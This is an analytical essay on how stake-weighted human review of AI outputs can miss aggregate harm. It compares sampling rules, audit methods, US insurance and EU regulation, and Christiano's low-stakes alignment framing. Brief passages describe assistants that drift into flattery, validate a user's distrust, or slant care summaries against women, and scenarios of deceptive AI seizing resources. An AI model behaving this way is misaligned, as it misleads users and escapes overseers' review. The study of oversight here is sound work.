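# Aggregate harm from low-stakes AI outputs that consequence-weighted review rarely inspects

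## Consequence-weighted review and the small harms it can miss

Consequence-weighted review is human checking of AI outputs in which outputs with higher estimated stakes are more likely to be reviewed. An output's stake is the loss expected if it is wrong, as estimated before review. A bank that drafts customer letters with a language model might have staff read every letter about a foreclosure but none about a new branch address. Auditors and content moderators have long worked this way, and organisations now do the same with AI-written code and with AI agents, programs that carry out chains of actions on someone's behalf. This kind of review can miss aggregate harm, which is the total harm from a whole class of outputs, however small each part. An error that costs a few dollars doesn't justify a reviewer's time, but the same error in half a million letters may cost more than all the errors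 the reviewers caught.

Checking every output would solve the problem, but it often defeats the purpose of the tool. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that the economic benefit depends on how much effort checking takes compared with doing the work. Copying fields out of forms is tedious but quick to verify, so the tool is worth using even if a person checks everything. In judgement-heavy work, checking a decision takes nearly as much effort as making it, so full review cancels out the savings.

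Volume makes this worse. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the growth, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. More accurate models do not necessarily offset the added volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because of AI and halves its error rate through better screening. Harmful approvals still rise by half. For agents, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of each action as impossible once chains of actions grow long. It recommends human decisions at set points instead, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

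### From a stake score to a review rule

Meta scores Facebook and Instagram posts for human review by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules, according to a page last updated in November 2024. These are users' posts, but the same design applies to AI outputs. Severity and spread measure the stakes, while likelihood measures the chance of error. Practical scores often mix the two, even though a letter can have very high stakes and almost certainly be right.

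A review rule uses the scores and the review budget to set each output's inclusion probability, which is the chance that the rule picks it for review. The *Thematic review* of audit sampling by the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, lists three broad options for auditors: examining all items, selecting specific items, and drawing a sample. Of the three main families of consequence-weighted rules for AI outputs, two select specific items and one draws a sample.

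Under a threshold rule, no person has to check an output that scores below a fixed line. Adams and colleagues describe such a rule in production at Meta, where a system called RADAR scores each code change for its likelihood of causing harm, chiefly a production incident. An AI-written change can enter the codebase without human review if it ranks in the safest half of changes and comes from an automated source with a good safety record, or if it ranks in the safest fifth and comes from another AI source. "Unreviewed" here means unreviewed by people, since a language model still reads the change. Any sign of risk sends it to a person, and a human can reject it during a short delay before it takes effect. Because the score chiefly reflects the risk of an incident, a change that makes an error message slightly more confusing, but never causes an incident, has no obvious way of raising its score.

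A ranking rule sorts outputs by score and gives reviewers as many from the top as they have time for, so the workload is fixed and the cut-off score varies. With a threshold, the workload varies instead. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, score each answer by multiplying the chance of error by how readily a reviewer could correct the error and by its impact, then dividing by the cost of the review. Reviewers could see only 144 of the 720 answers in their benchmark. Half of the 720 were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have left 216 wrong answers unread.

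In Park and colleagues' study, the kinds of error that fell below the review cutoff are more revealing than their number. In the run that they break down by type of error, the queue caught nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of their evidence. Those answers had twice the impact score of the wrong numbers but ranked low because they were hard to repair. The errors were planted and the impact scores were assigned by type, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in an office, but it does show that a ranking can exclude an entire kind of error.

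A proportional rule selects outputs at random, giving each a chance of review in proportion to its stake. If n reviews are available and the stakes of all outputs sum to S, an output with stake s has an inclusion probability of n × s ÷ S, up to a maximum of one. Auditors call this monetary unit sampling. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a help page for audit software, explains it by treating an account as a line of single cents. Each cent drawn from the line selects the whole record it belongs to, so a $1,000 record is four times as likely to be selected as a $250 one. In the page's worked example, five records total $11.75, and the two cents drawn select the $5.50 record and a 75-cent record, while a $3.50 record goes unexamined.

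Every item with a stake above zero thus has some chance of review, which neither a threshold nor a ranking offers, but that chance may be tiny. HighBond warns that a method weighted towards large amounts can miss problems in small transactions, and that these problems may be material in total.

### How small errors add up

Systematic bias is an error in the same direction across many outputs, so it adds up instead of cancelling. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, made a copy of each with only the gender changed, and had several language models summarise both versions. Google's 2024 model Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health when the subject was a man. One summary described a 78-year-old man as having "a complex medical history", while the summary for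 the otherwise identical woman mentioned that she lived alone in a town house.

Councils allocate care by need, so slightly understating the needs of thousands of women could change the services they receive, although Rickman compared texts and did not observe care decisions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap on the same records. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* attributes the difference to one model's training choices. A comparison of two models is weak evidence about the cause, but it is enough to show that the bias is avoidable.

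Drift is a gradual change in the quality or slant of outputs. Suppose a supplier updates its advice assistant every month, and each version agrees with users slightly more readily than the last. Someone who compares this month's answers with last month's finds nothing worth reporting, but after two years the assistant endorses plans that the first version would have questioned.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a related process within one person's history of use. A user keeps asking whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted, and the assistant keeps validating the same account, increasingly fitting its reassurance to what the user accepted before. This can happen without any change to the model. Li and colleagues offer the case as an illustration and do not claim that every system behaves this way.

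Correlated errors tend to occur together because the outputs share a model, a prompt or training data. If a benefits office's model gets one rule wrong, such as how to count a lodger's rent, the same mistake will appear in every letter to which the rule applies, and there may be thousands. That mistake could lead the office to overpay some households and underpay others, so correlated errors are not necessarily biased in one direction, although a single misread rule can easily produce both correlation and bias.

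Correlation also makes it unclear what counts as one output. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) studied how AI models classify the stated purposes of grants to US universities, where 799,675 grant records share only 121,070 distinct texts. One text, "Education", covers 45,082 records worth $13.9 billion, about 11% of all the money. A model labels the text once, so a wrong label would affect all of those records, though all the human and machine readers agreed on this one. If each record were scored separately, the label would look like tens of thousands of small decisions. Koomullil instead scores the shared text, so that its full dollar value counts when he selects texts for human reading.

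### Three ways to miss them

The simplest failure is that the review rule never selects the affected outputs. This is certain if they fall below the rule's threshold, and depends on chance if the rule samples outputs in proportion to their consequences. A larger review budget or a different rule would help.

A reviewer may also receive a faulty output and approve it. Auditors class this under nonsampling risk. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, notes that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement in a document he examines, which would make the procedure ineffective even if he examined every item. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that better models make the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets.

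Both sources concern unnoticed errors. A reviewer can also notice a ten-dollar error, judge it trivial and approve the letter, which is sensible for that one letter. Whether or not the reviewer notices the error, the office records the letter as approved. If managers then treat approvals as evidence of quality, they count the letter as evidence that there are no errors.

The hardest case is when no single item is wrong and the fault exists only in the pattern. Rickman's summaries come close to this. He searched them for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original records and found 18 invented ones in about 1.6 million opportunities, so a reviewer who checked a summary against its record would almost never have found a false diagnosis. The reviewer might have thought it vague to say that a woman had suffered "health complications". But no office has the paired summary, which says that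 a man with the same record had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the vagueness looks like a slant only when the two are compared.

Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for the general mistake of underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They warn against inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found an unacceptable response in the sample.

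*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds the same structure in research done by AI agents. It separates output-level failures, where an agent's result is incorrect, from aggregation-level failures, where each result is correct up to its stated uncertainty but the uncertainties are correlated. Ten reassuring studies that rest on the same doubtful assumption could each pass review, but together they provide little more evidence than one study, and a reader who treats them as independent will be far too confident. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and holds that AI systems make errors at rates and in patterns that output review does not detect. That is too strong as a general claim, because *Automated alignment is harder than you think* grants that many of the errors in current AI research output are relatively easy to catch.

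Reviews can miss errors of the same kind in different ways. The misread benefits rule makes every letter that relies on it wrong, so a careful reader could find the error in a single letter, but only if someone selects one of those letters for review. The assistant's flattery might go unnoticed even if reviewers read every answer it gave.

### A million outputs a month

A hypothetical example makes it easier to compare the review rules. Each month, an organisation's AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs of two kinds, and its staff have time for 2,000 reviews.

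| Group | Outputs a month | Stake of each | Total stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stake | 10,000 | $990 | $9.9 million |
| Low-stake | 990,000 | $10 | $9.9 million |

The total stake is what the organisation would lose if every output in the group were wrong, which is not expected to happen. The actual harm depends on how many outputs are wrong and whether their errors offset one another. The example gives both groups the same total stake so that the total alone provides no reason to prioritise either one. Real outputs do not divide so neatly into two groups. The example also assumes that the scores are accurate and that losses can simply be added together, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

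People who accept all of these figures can still disagree about where the 2,000 reviews should go. One view is that they should go where the consequences are greatest. Meta defends its ordering of posts this way, saying its reviewers had been spending too much time on low-severity material and too little on the worst. Another view is that small errors must be judged together, so the 990,000 low-stakes outputs should be scrutinized as a single $9.9 million exposure. A third is that small harms can accumulate into a gradual loss of control, in which people become less able to steer institutions and AI systems, with no single takeover event. People who hold this view doubt that losses simply add up, because each small harm may also weaken the people and institutions that would have to notice the next. Li and colleagues build on related work by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes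 decisive from accumulative existential risk, but they do not assume that accumulative harms are as severe as a catastrophe.

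## How much low-value work each review rule inspects

In the running example, anywhere from 0 to 1,980 of the 2,000 monthly reviews go to $10 outputs, depending on how strongly the review rule favours high-stakes outputs.

If reviewers rank outputs by stakes, they inspect none of the $10 outputs. The 10,000 high-stakes outputs come first, and reviewers have time for only a fifth of them, so the budget would have to grow more than fivefold before anyone read a $10 output. A threshold anywhere between $10 and $990 also excludes the $10 outputs, and here it would leave the staff with all 10,000 high-stakes outputs to read.

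The remaining rules give each output a weight and divide the reviews in proportion to the weights. If the weight is the square of the stake, a high-stake output weighs 990 × 990 = 980,100 and a low-stake one weighs 10 × 10 = 100. The 10,000 high-stake outputs then weigh 9,801 million in total, and the 990,000 low-stake outputs weigh 99 million. The low-stake outputs have 1% of the total weight, so they get 1% of the reviews, which is 20. Few organisations would square a stake on purpose, but a score that multiplies two factors, such as the sum at risk and the importance of the customer, comes close to doing so when both factors rise together.

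If each output is weighted by its stake, the small and large outputs each have a total weight of $9.9 million, so each group gets 1,000 reviews. The formula for the inclusion probability gives the same result, since each of the 990,000 small outputs has a 2,000 × $10 ÷ $19.8 million, or 1 in 990, chance of review. A uniform sample gives every output the same chance of 2,000 in a million, or 1 in 500, so on average it picks 1,980 small outputs and 20 large ones.

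| Rule | High-stake reviews | Low-stake reviews | Chance of review for one $10 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 2,000 | 0 | none |
| Square of the stake | 1,980 | 20 | 1 in 49,500 |
| Proportional to stake | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
| Uniform | 20 | 1,980 | 1 in 500 |

Each weighted rule sets an output's weight to its stake raised to some power k. In this example, the ratio of low-stake to high-stake reviews is 99 to the power (1 − k). Uniform sampling is k = 0 and proportional weighting is k = 1. Above k = 1, reviews of low-stake outputs fall quickly, to 183 a month at k = 1.5 and about one every five months at k = 3. As k grows without limit, the rule becomes a ranking by stake.

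### A fault in one small output in a hundred

Suppose a fault makes 1% of the low-stake outputs wrong. At $10 each, the 9,900 wrong outputs would cost the organisation $99,000 a month, as much as it would lose if 100 high-stake outputs failed outright.

Under a ranking, nobody ever sees a faulty small output, but random review can find one. Each randomly chosen small output has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that n reviews all miss the fault is 0.99 to the power n. With 20 reviews in a month, that chance is about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of seeing at least one case. With 1,000 reviews, the chance of missing every case falls to about 1 in 23,000. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes 299 reviews, which is a small number compared with 990,000 outputs and well within a budget of 2,000.

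These figures assume that a reviewer who opens a faulty output recognises the fault. They are the same whether the 9,900 errors have one cause or thousands, because outputs are drawn at random either way. Finding one error is more useful if the errors share a cause, because someone who traces it to the prompt or the model can correct all the other cases at once.

### From ten findings to $99,000

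Under proportional weighting, the 1,000 reviews of small outputs find ten $10 errors on average. A manager who sees $100 of errors a month in the review log could reasonably decide that they are not worth an engineer's afternoon. If 1% of the high-stake outputs were also wrong, the same log would contain ten errors of $990, or $9,900 in all. The high-stake problem would look 99 times as large as the small-output problem, although each costs the organisation $99,000.

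The log is misleading because the two kinds of finding represent different numbers of outputs. Reviewers checked one in 990 small outputs and one in ten large outputs. Each $10 error they found therefore represents 990 such errors, and each $990 error represents ten. Both come to $9,900, so ten findings of either kind project to $99,000.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator calculates total harm by summing yᵢ ÷ πᵢ over all reviewed outputs, where yᵢ is the harm output i caused and πᵢ is the probability that it was selected for review. De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, trace it to a 1952 paper in which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson showed that a sample can give unbiased estimates even when some units are more likely to be selected than others. "Unbiased" means correct on average over all the samples the rule might have drawn. An output with harm y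 enters the sample with probability π and counts for y ÷ π when it does, so on average it contributes exactly y.

The method works only if every inclusion probability is known and above zero. Ranking gives low-stake outputs no chance of review, and no later calculation can correct for their absence from the sample. Under PCAOB's sampling standard, all items in the population should likewise have an opportunity to be selected, and auditors must project the errors they find to the population. In the standard's example, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds $3,000 of overstatement, and divides by the sampled fraction, one twentieth, to project $60,000. The auditor adds errors from items he chose to examine in full at face value, because those items don't represent any others.

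An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in any one month when the sample is tiny. Under the squared weights, 20 reviews cover 990,000 small outputs, so each reviewed output represents 49,500 and a single $10 error projects to $495,000. The estimate would be zero in about four months out of five, and five times the true loss in most of the others. With 1,000 reviews, the standard deviation (the typical size of a miss) is about $31,000 on a true loss of $99,000. That is rough, but good enough to show a manager that the loss is far more than $100.

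Statisticians can reduce the effect of extreme weights, but they can't recover information that 20 reviews didn't collect. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), which deals with audits of error-prone measurements, divides by the sum of the weights in the sample drawn instead of by the known population size. The resulting estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, but it varies less from sample to sample. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* modifies the smallest inclusion probabilities before dividing by them, also to reduce the overall error.

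Projection has worked on real AI output. In his study of grant descriptions, Koomullil compared eight ways of predicting which grants were for research, and their totals ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After he corrected each total with a weighted sample of human readings, they agreed to within $0.4 billion. Changing the human reader moved the estimate far more, by $3.93 billion, or 2.7 times the sampling interval. Projection scales up each reviewer's judgements, so if a reviewer in the running example dismisses a $10 error as trivial and records the output as sound, the estimate falls by $9,900.

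### How auditors sample by the dollar

*Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, from the National Academies Press, describes how to draw a monetary unit sample at fixed intervals. The auditor lists the items with a running total and divides the grand total by the number of items to examine. In the running example, $19.8 million divided by 2,000 gives an interval of $9,900. The auditor picks a random dollar within the first interval, then takes every 9,900th dollar after it, and reviews the output each chosen dollar belongs to. If the list is sorted by stake, every interval contains either ten large outputs or 990 small ones, and the auditor reviews one of them. An item larger than the interval is certain to be selected, so auditors examine such items separately.

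Auditors took up the method because ordinary sampling theory works badly when errors are rare, as they tend to be in accounts. The National Academies volume reports a median error rate of 2.4% across 55 sets of customer accounts, even though researchers had picked those sets because they contained many errors. Horgan (1994), in her doctoral thesis *Monetary-Unit Sampling*, calculates that when 1% of items are wrong, a random sample of 30 shows no errors 74% of the time and a sample of 60 shows none 55% of the time. When a sample shows no errors, the textbook estimates of the total error and its standard deviation are both zero, which would imply that the auditor is certain the total error is zero.

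In 1963, Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, presented a way round this. His method sets an upper limit on the total error even when the sample is clean, meaning that it contains no errors. It assumes that errors are overstatements and that none exceeds the recorded value of its item. For a clean sample, the limit is the sampling interval times a reliability factor. If the auditor accepts a 1% risk of wrongly passing the account, this factor is 4.61, according to Lakis and Masiulevičius (2017) in *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method*. Had the 1,000 reviews of small outputs found no errors, the organisation could have put its loss in that group below about $46,000. With only 20 clean reviews, the limit would have been more than $2 million.

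When errors turn up, Stringer's limit is usually far above the true amount, according to simulation studies that Horgan reviews, so it can lead auditors to reject acceptable accounts. Horgan still cites a 1982 finding that over 90% of the UK firms that used statistical sampling to evaluate total error used some form of the method. But many auditors do not sample statistically at all. Lakis and Masiulevičius cite a 2007 survey in which only 5.3% of Lithuanian auditors used statistical sampling.

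Sampling by the dollar also suits accounts because larger items are wrong more often. For customer accounts in the National Academies Press volume, the median error rate was 2.4% when counted by item and 4.0% when counted by dollar. There is no general reason to expect higher-stakes AI outputs to be wrong more often. A team that tests its model heavily on foreclosure letters and hardly at all on address notices may well have a higher error rate on the notices.

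The method's main weakness is that it selects by recorded value. An invoice entered at $10 that should read $990 has the selection chance of a $10 invoice, so the worse the understatement, the less likely an auditor is to find it. Horgan leaves creditors' accounts out of her study because errors there tend to be understatements. The equivalent for AI outputs is a stake score that is too low. Suppose 100 outputs scored at $10 really have a stake of $990, and all of them are wrong. The loss is again $99,000, but each output has a 1 in 990 chance of review, and the chance of catching any of them in a month is about 10%. With correct scores, reviewers would have caught about ten.

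Items recorded at zero cannot be drawn, so auditors have to examine them separately. Lakis and Masiulevičius mention a proposal to add a small constant to zero values so that they can be drawn, but they don't think this or similar proposals solve all the method's problems. Items missing from the list are a bigger problem. The PCAOB points out that an auditor cannot find omitted debts by sampling the recorded ones and has to sample another source, such as later payments. By the same logic, sampling an assistant's answers cannot find the warnings it should have sent but didn't.

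HighBond warns that dollar-weighted samples can miss material problems in small transactions. That risk is lower in the running example, where small outputs receive 1,000 of the 2,000 reviews, mostly because the sample is so large. Horgan suggests that 65 items is close to what auditors use in practice. Proportional weighting would still send half of those 65 reviews to the small outputs, but with only 32 or 33 reviews, reviewers would have about a 28% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of items. The share going to small outputs also depends on how much of the total stake they hold. If each had a stake of $1 instead of $10, the group would hold about 9% of the total and get about 182 of the 2,000 reviews. The same 1% fault would then cost $9,900 a month, and reviewers would have an 84% chance of seeing it.

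### When small outputs deserve more than their share

Proportional weighting allocates the same amount of review to each dollar at stake. Jerzy Neyman set out a better rule in 1934 for estimating a total, such as total harm, as precisely as possible. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) applies it to the evaluation of AI models. Under Neyman allocation, each group's share of the sample is proportional to N × S, where N is the number of items in the group and S is the standard deviation, within the group, of the quantity being measured. A group of similar items needs fewer reviews than a varied group of the same size, because a few of the similar items are enough to represent the rest.

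In the running example, an output with stake s either causes a loss of s, with probability p, or no loss. The standard deviation of that loss is s × √(p(1 − p)), so N × S is the group's total stake multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). If both groups have the same error rate, this factor is the same for both and doesn't affect how reviews are divided. Each group then gets 1,000 reviews, as under proportional weighting, because both have a total stake of $9.9 million.

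If the small outputs err at 4% and the large ones at 1%, the factor is 0.196 for the small outputs and 0.0995 for the large ones. The small outputs then get 0.196 ÷ (0.196 + 0.0995), or 66%, of the 2,000 reviews, which is about 1,326. With the error rates swapped, they would get about a third.

Getting this split exactly right improves the estimate only slightly. At those error rates the true monthly loss is $495,000, of which $396,000 comes from small outputs. The standard deviation of the estimate is about $65,000 under Neyman allocation and $68,000 with 1,000 reviews in each group. A badly wrong split raises it much more. With only 20 reviews of small outputs, it is about $434,000, almost as large as the loss itself. With 1,980 reviews of small outputs and only 20 of large ones, it is roughly $224,000. Uniform sampling reviews many small outputs, but it measures the total poorly when a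 few outputs carry half the stake.

In *Sampling Techniques*, Cochran (1977) works through a similar case with real data, estimating the total 1930 population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24. A simple random sample gives a standard error of about 2.4 million people on a total of 19.6 million. Dividing the cities into the 16 largest and the other 48, then sampling each group in proportion to its number of cities (six large and 18 small), reduces the error to 1.4 million. Taking twelve from each group reduces it to about 1.0 million. Neyman's formula, applied to Cochran's figures, gives almost exactly this equal split, because the much greater variation among the large cities nearly offsets the fact that there are three times as many small ones.

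Neyman allocation requires spreads that nobody knows in advance, because they depend on which outputs are wrong, and the reviews are meant to find that out. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), on human audits of AI outputs, therefore treats the ideal split as a benchmark that no auditor can use directly. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) estimates the spreads from AI judges' scores before any human labelling, and reports that this can help or harm. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses the same problem in surveys that combine human answers with a language model's predictions, where the relevant variance differs by question.

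Reviewers can estimate each group's spread with a pilot, but a small pilot can miss the errors in low-stakes outputs. Suppose reviewers read 20 outputs when the true error rate is 4%. There is a 44% chance that all 20 are sound. The estimated spread is then zero and the formula assigns the group no further reviews, so nobody collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Morikawa and colleagues found that rules that treat pilot estimates as exact can perform more than ten times worse when the pilot is small. Their method randomly draws each group's spread from the range consistent with the data, so a group with few reviews keeps getting more. On a set of real online comments, it reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7–14% compared with giving every group the same number of reviews.

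Koomullil reports a larger gain from a related design, and a similar danger. He used part of a budget of 100 human labels in a first round, predicted from the results where the machine labels were most doubtful, and used the remaining labels there. The typical error of the estimated total was 42% lower than with sampling in proportion to dollars. The gain nearly vanished under one setting of the prediction model, and with badly calibrated predictions the pure Neyman version did worse than plain dollar sampling. Even with good predictions, that version's stated margins of error were too narrow unless every text kept some minimum chance of review. This is one argument for a random floor, a part of the budget reserved for outputs picked regardless of their stake.

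Neyman's formula also implies that an organisation would need extreme beliefs about error rates to justify steep weights as a way of measuring harm. Suppose 1% of the large outputs are wrong. Then 20 reviews is the right number for the small ones only if their error rate is about one in a million, or roughly one wrong output a month among 990,000. An organisation might have evidence for a rate that low, but reviewing 20 small outputs a month would take thousands of years to provide it.

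Cut-offs, rankings and steeper weights therefore leave small outputs with too little review, but weighting reviews in proportion to stake does not by itself do so, provided that the scores are roughly right and the sample is large enough. No selection rule can stop managers from judging each finding by its own size, which also leads them to neglect small outputs. A manager who closes ten $10 tickets as trivial learns almost nothing from the 1,000 reviews that produced them.

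## The case for concentrating review on consequential outputs

Most organisations review outputs mainly to catch errors before they cause losses, rather than to measure total harm, and few methods do that better than reviewing the highest-stakes outputs first. Suppose 1% of the outputs in each group of the running example are wrong, and reviewers correct every error they find. Reviewing a $990 output then saves $9.90 on average, while reviewing a $10 output saves 10 cents. If all 2,000 reviews go to large outputs, they save $19,800 a month. Proportional weighting, which measures total harm well because it comes close to Neyman's split, saves $10,000, and a uniform sample saves $396.

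Low-stakes outputs would have to be wrong 99 times as often as high-stakes ones before reviewing one prevented as much loss. Supporters of concentrating review can accept that sampling low-stakes outputs reveals hidden losses and still object to it, because each address notice a reviewer checks takes the place of a foreclosure letter.

AI makes review time scarcer when it produces more than people have time to check, as happened with code changes at Meta. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece by the programme executive Matthew Arthurs, argues that simply reviewing a smaller percentage does not solve the problem, because an audit percentage means little unless we know what kind of decision it applies to. He proposes that insurers first decide which decisions AI may make, which it may only advise on, and which should stay with people.

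### Errors that can be put right later

The calculation above treats every loss as final, but many small losses can be reversed. A customer who receives the wrong branch address can ring the bank and get the right one. A family that loses its house to a mistaken foreclosure may win compensation years later without getting the house back. If an error can be fully repaired afterwards, checking the output before release avoids only the trouble of repairing it and any harm in the meantime, which may be very little for a wrong address.

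The stakes of an error don't always determine how easily it can be reversed. A bank can often recall a large mistaken transfer if it acts quickly, while a small misstatement in a medical file may affect treatment before anyone notices it.

The people affected by errors also report some of them, without using any of the review budget. If 1% of the small outputs are wrong and one affected recipient in 100 complains, the organisation receives 99 complaints a month. Spending all 2,000 reviews on small outputs would cover about one in 500 of them and find only about 20 of the errors. Recipients therefore report more errors than reviewers would find whenever more than one affected recipient in 500 complains.

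The likelihood that recipients will complain about errors is probably the best argument for leaving small outputs unreviewed, but it works only for faults they can see and have a reason to report, such as a wrong address. If a benefits office misreads the rule on lodgers, the households it underpaid will complain, but those it overpaid have little reason to. In Rickman's comparison, Gemma's care summaries tended to play down women's needs. A woman with such a summary might not notice the slant, because she would not have a man's summary to compare it with.

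### Insurance regulation in the United States

US state insurance regulators have adopted a version of this view through their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In a model bulletin for states to issue to insurers, NAIC (2023) expects each insurer to keep a written programme for its AI systems, with controls on each use that are "commensurate with" both the risk of unlawful outcomes for consumers and the degree of potential harm. A model that helps deny claims would need tighter controls than a chatbot that gives out office hours. Roughly half the states have adopted the bulletin, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

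NAIC defines the degree of potential harm as the severity of the economic impact that "a consumer" might experience. This is close to the stake of a single output and doesn't grow with the number of people affected, so overcharging a million customers by $2 each is no more severe than overcharging one customer by $2. NAIC also lists five factors for insurers to consider when they judge risk, including the nature of the decision and the extent of human involvement, but not the number of consumers. The bulletin leaves insurers to decide whether to count volume as part of the "risk" of an unlawful outcome.

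The bulletin does cover some faults that appear only across many decisions. Insurers' decisions must not be unfairly discriminatory, whatever the sum involved, and NAIC encourages testing for errors and bias and lists model drift among the things to assess. An insurer can't detect discrimination from one customer's premium, so to test for it properly, the insurer has to examine data from ordinary cases as well as severe ones.

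Draft questions for state examiners focus more on volume. Under NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, examiners can ask whether AI systems that affect consumers handle high-volume transactions, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, how it assesses reversibility, and whether it tracks complaints. The most detailed questions about individual models apply only to high-risk ones, and insurers set their own criteria for high risk.

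A later draft, version 7.0, also limits questions about model data to high-risk models, as The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) reports. It adds tests of human review, in which examiners would consider whether reviewers have the authority to reverse a decision and the experience to judge the tool, and whether measures such as override rates show that the process works. The drafting group planned to present this version for adoption in mid-November 2026.

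Some regulators are also looking at how fast a system can change. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* describes an August 2026 presentation that named five considerations for judging an AI use, starting with the importance of the decision and including how quickly the system's behaviour can change through drift or supplier updates. A low-risk label is less reliable if the supplier replaces the model every month.

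### The EU AI Act sorts systems

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but the article does not require a person to read every output.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. The law firm Cooley dates the Omnibus's entry into force to 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products.

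The Act classifies systems by their intended use and doesn't rank individual outputs by the harm they could cause, as review rules do. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk whether it rejects someone for a weekend job or a senior post. A general writing assistant usually isn't, even though one of its letters could misstate an appeal deadline and cause the recipient to lose her home. An employer with a high-risk system still has to decide which of the system's outputs staff will read.

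One advantage of sorting by system is that the oversight duty covers every output of a high-risk system, including a slight bias spread across thousands of routine rejections. The duty would not cover a similar bias in a system outside the high-risk class. The amendments also narrow that class, because systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or convenience do not count as safety components.

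EU lawmakers acknowledged that bias can also do harm outside the high-risk class. The European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can effectively shut some groups out of public services. The amended law therefore lets providers and users of other AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The change makes it easier for organisations to check lower-risk systems for bias but does not require them to. The high-risk duties are still more than a year away, so nobody can yet say from experience whether the Act classes the right systems as high-risk.

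### When only the average matters

Both sets of rules assume that a decision that can do little harm needs little control. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), argued that a long series of such decisions might turn out well. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of preventing a disaster in a situation that training hadn't covered.

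He called a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. The system's average behaviour matters instead, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers don't need to foresee every difficult case before release, because they can evaluate the system's decisions as cases arise and train it on the results. When circumstances change, for instance because a government introduces a new benefit, the system will perform badly at first and improve as it is trained on the new cases. The mistakes made in the meantime do little harm because each is small. If the training objective is good, average performance should approach that of a well-aligned system.

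Christiano also stated the goal mathematically. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the largest difference that any one decision can make to total value, and k the delay, in decisions, before the system learns from a given decision. The total shortfall compared with an aligned system should be at most of the order of ρ × k × √T. The average shortfall per decision would then be at most of the order of ρ × k ÷ √T, a bound that halves when the number of decisions quadruples.

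To justify this, Christiano splits the total shortfall into one loss per decision. Each loss is the difference between the aligned system's choice and the actual one, assuming that every later decision is aligned. For convex problems, which are mathematically well-behaved, a standard training method provably keeps the sum of these losses to the order of √T. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, so he relies on a looser argument there, that when training fails to find the best model, the failure limits aligned and unaligned systems alike.

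The product ρ × k is the damage the system can do before it is retrained. In the running example, the small outputs put $9.9 million at stake in each cycle with monthly retraining. The figure would be about $330,000 with daily retraining and about $119 million with yearly retraining. Whether $10 outputs are low-stakes in Christiano's sense therefore depends on how many the system produces before anyone can correct it.

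Christiano offered the low-stakes assumption as a simplification, so that researchers could solve an easier problem first. A reader wrote in a summary that the assumption is not expected to be true in practice, and Christiano accepted the summary as accurate. The assumption excludes, for example, AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources. He also warned that AI could do great damage even if every decision were low-stakes. Even if safeguards slowed every large change, many small changes that people didn't understand could still make the situation worse. He had described a related failure scenario in 2019.

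In a later comment, another reader claimed that researchers could declare victory on the low-stakes problem because existing techniques were good enough, though not close to formally proven. As support, the commenter pointed out that AI disaster scenarios now rely more on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly and irreversibly. The commenter cited no experiment, and a shift in the scenarios people write about is weak evidence of how well training works. Even if the commenter is right, the claim is about systems that receive continual feedback, so it offers no reassurance about letters that nobody reads.

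### Feedback, judgement and time

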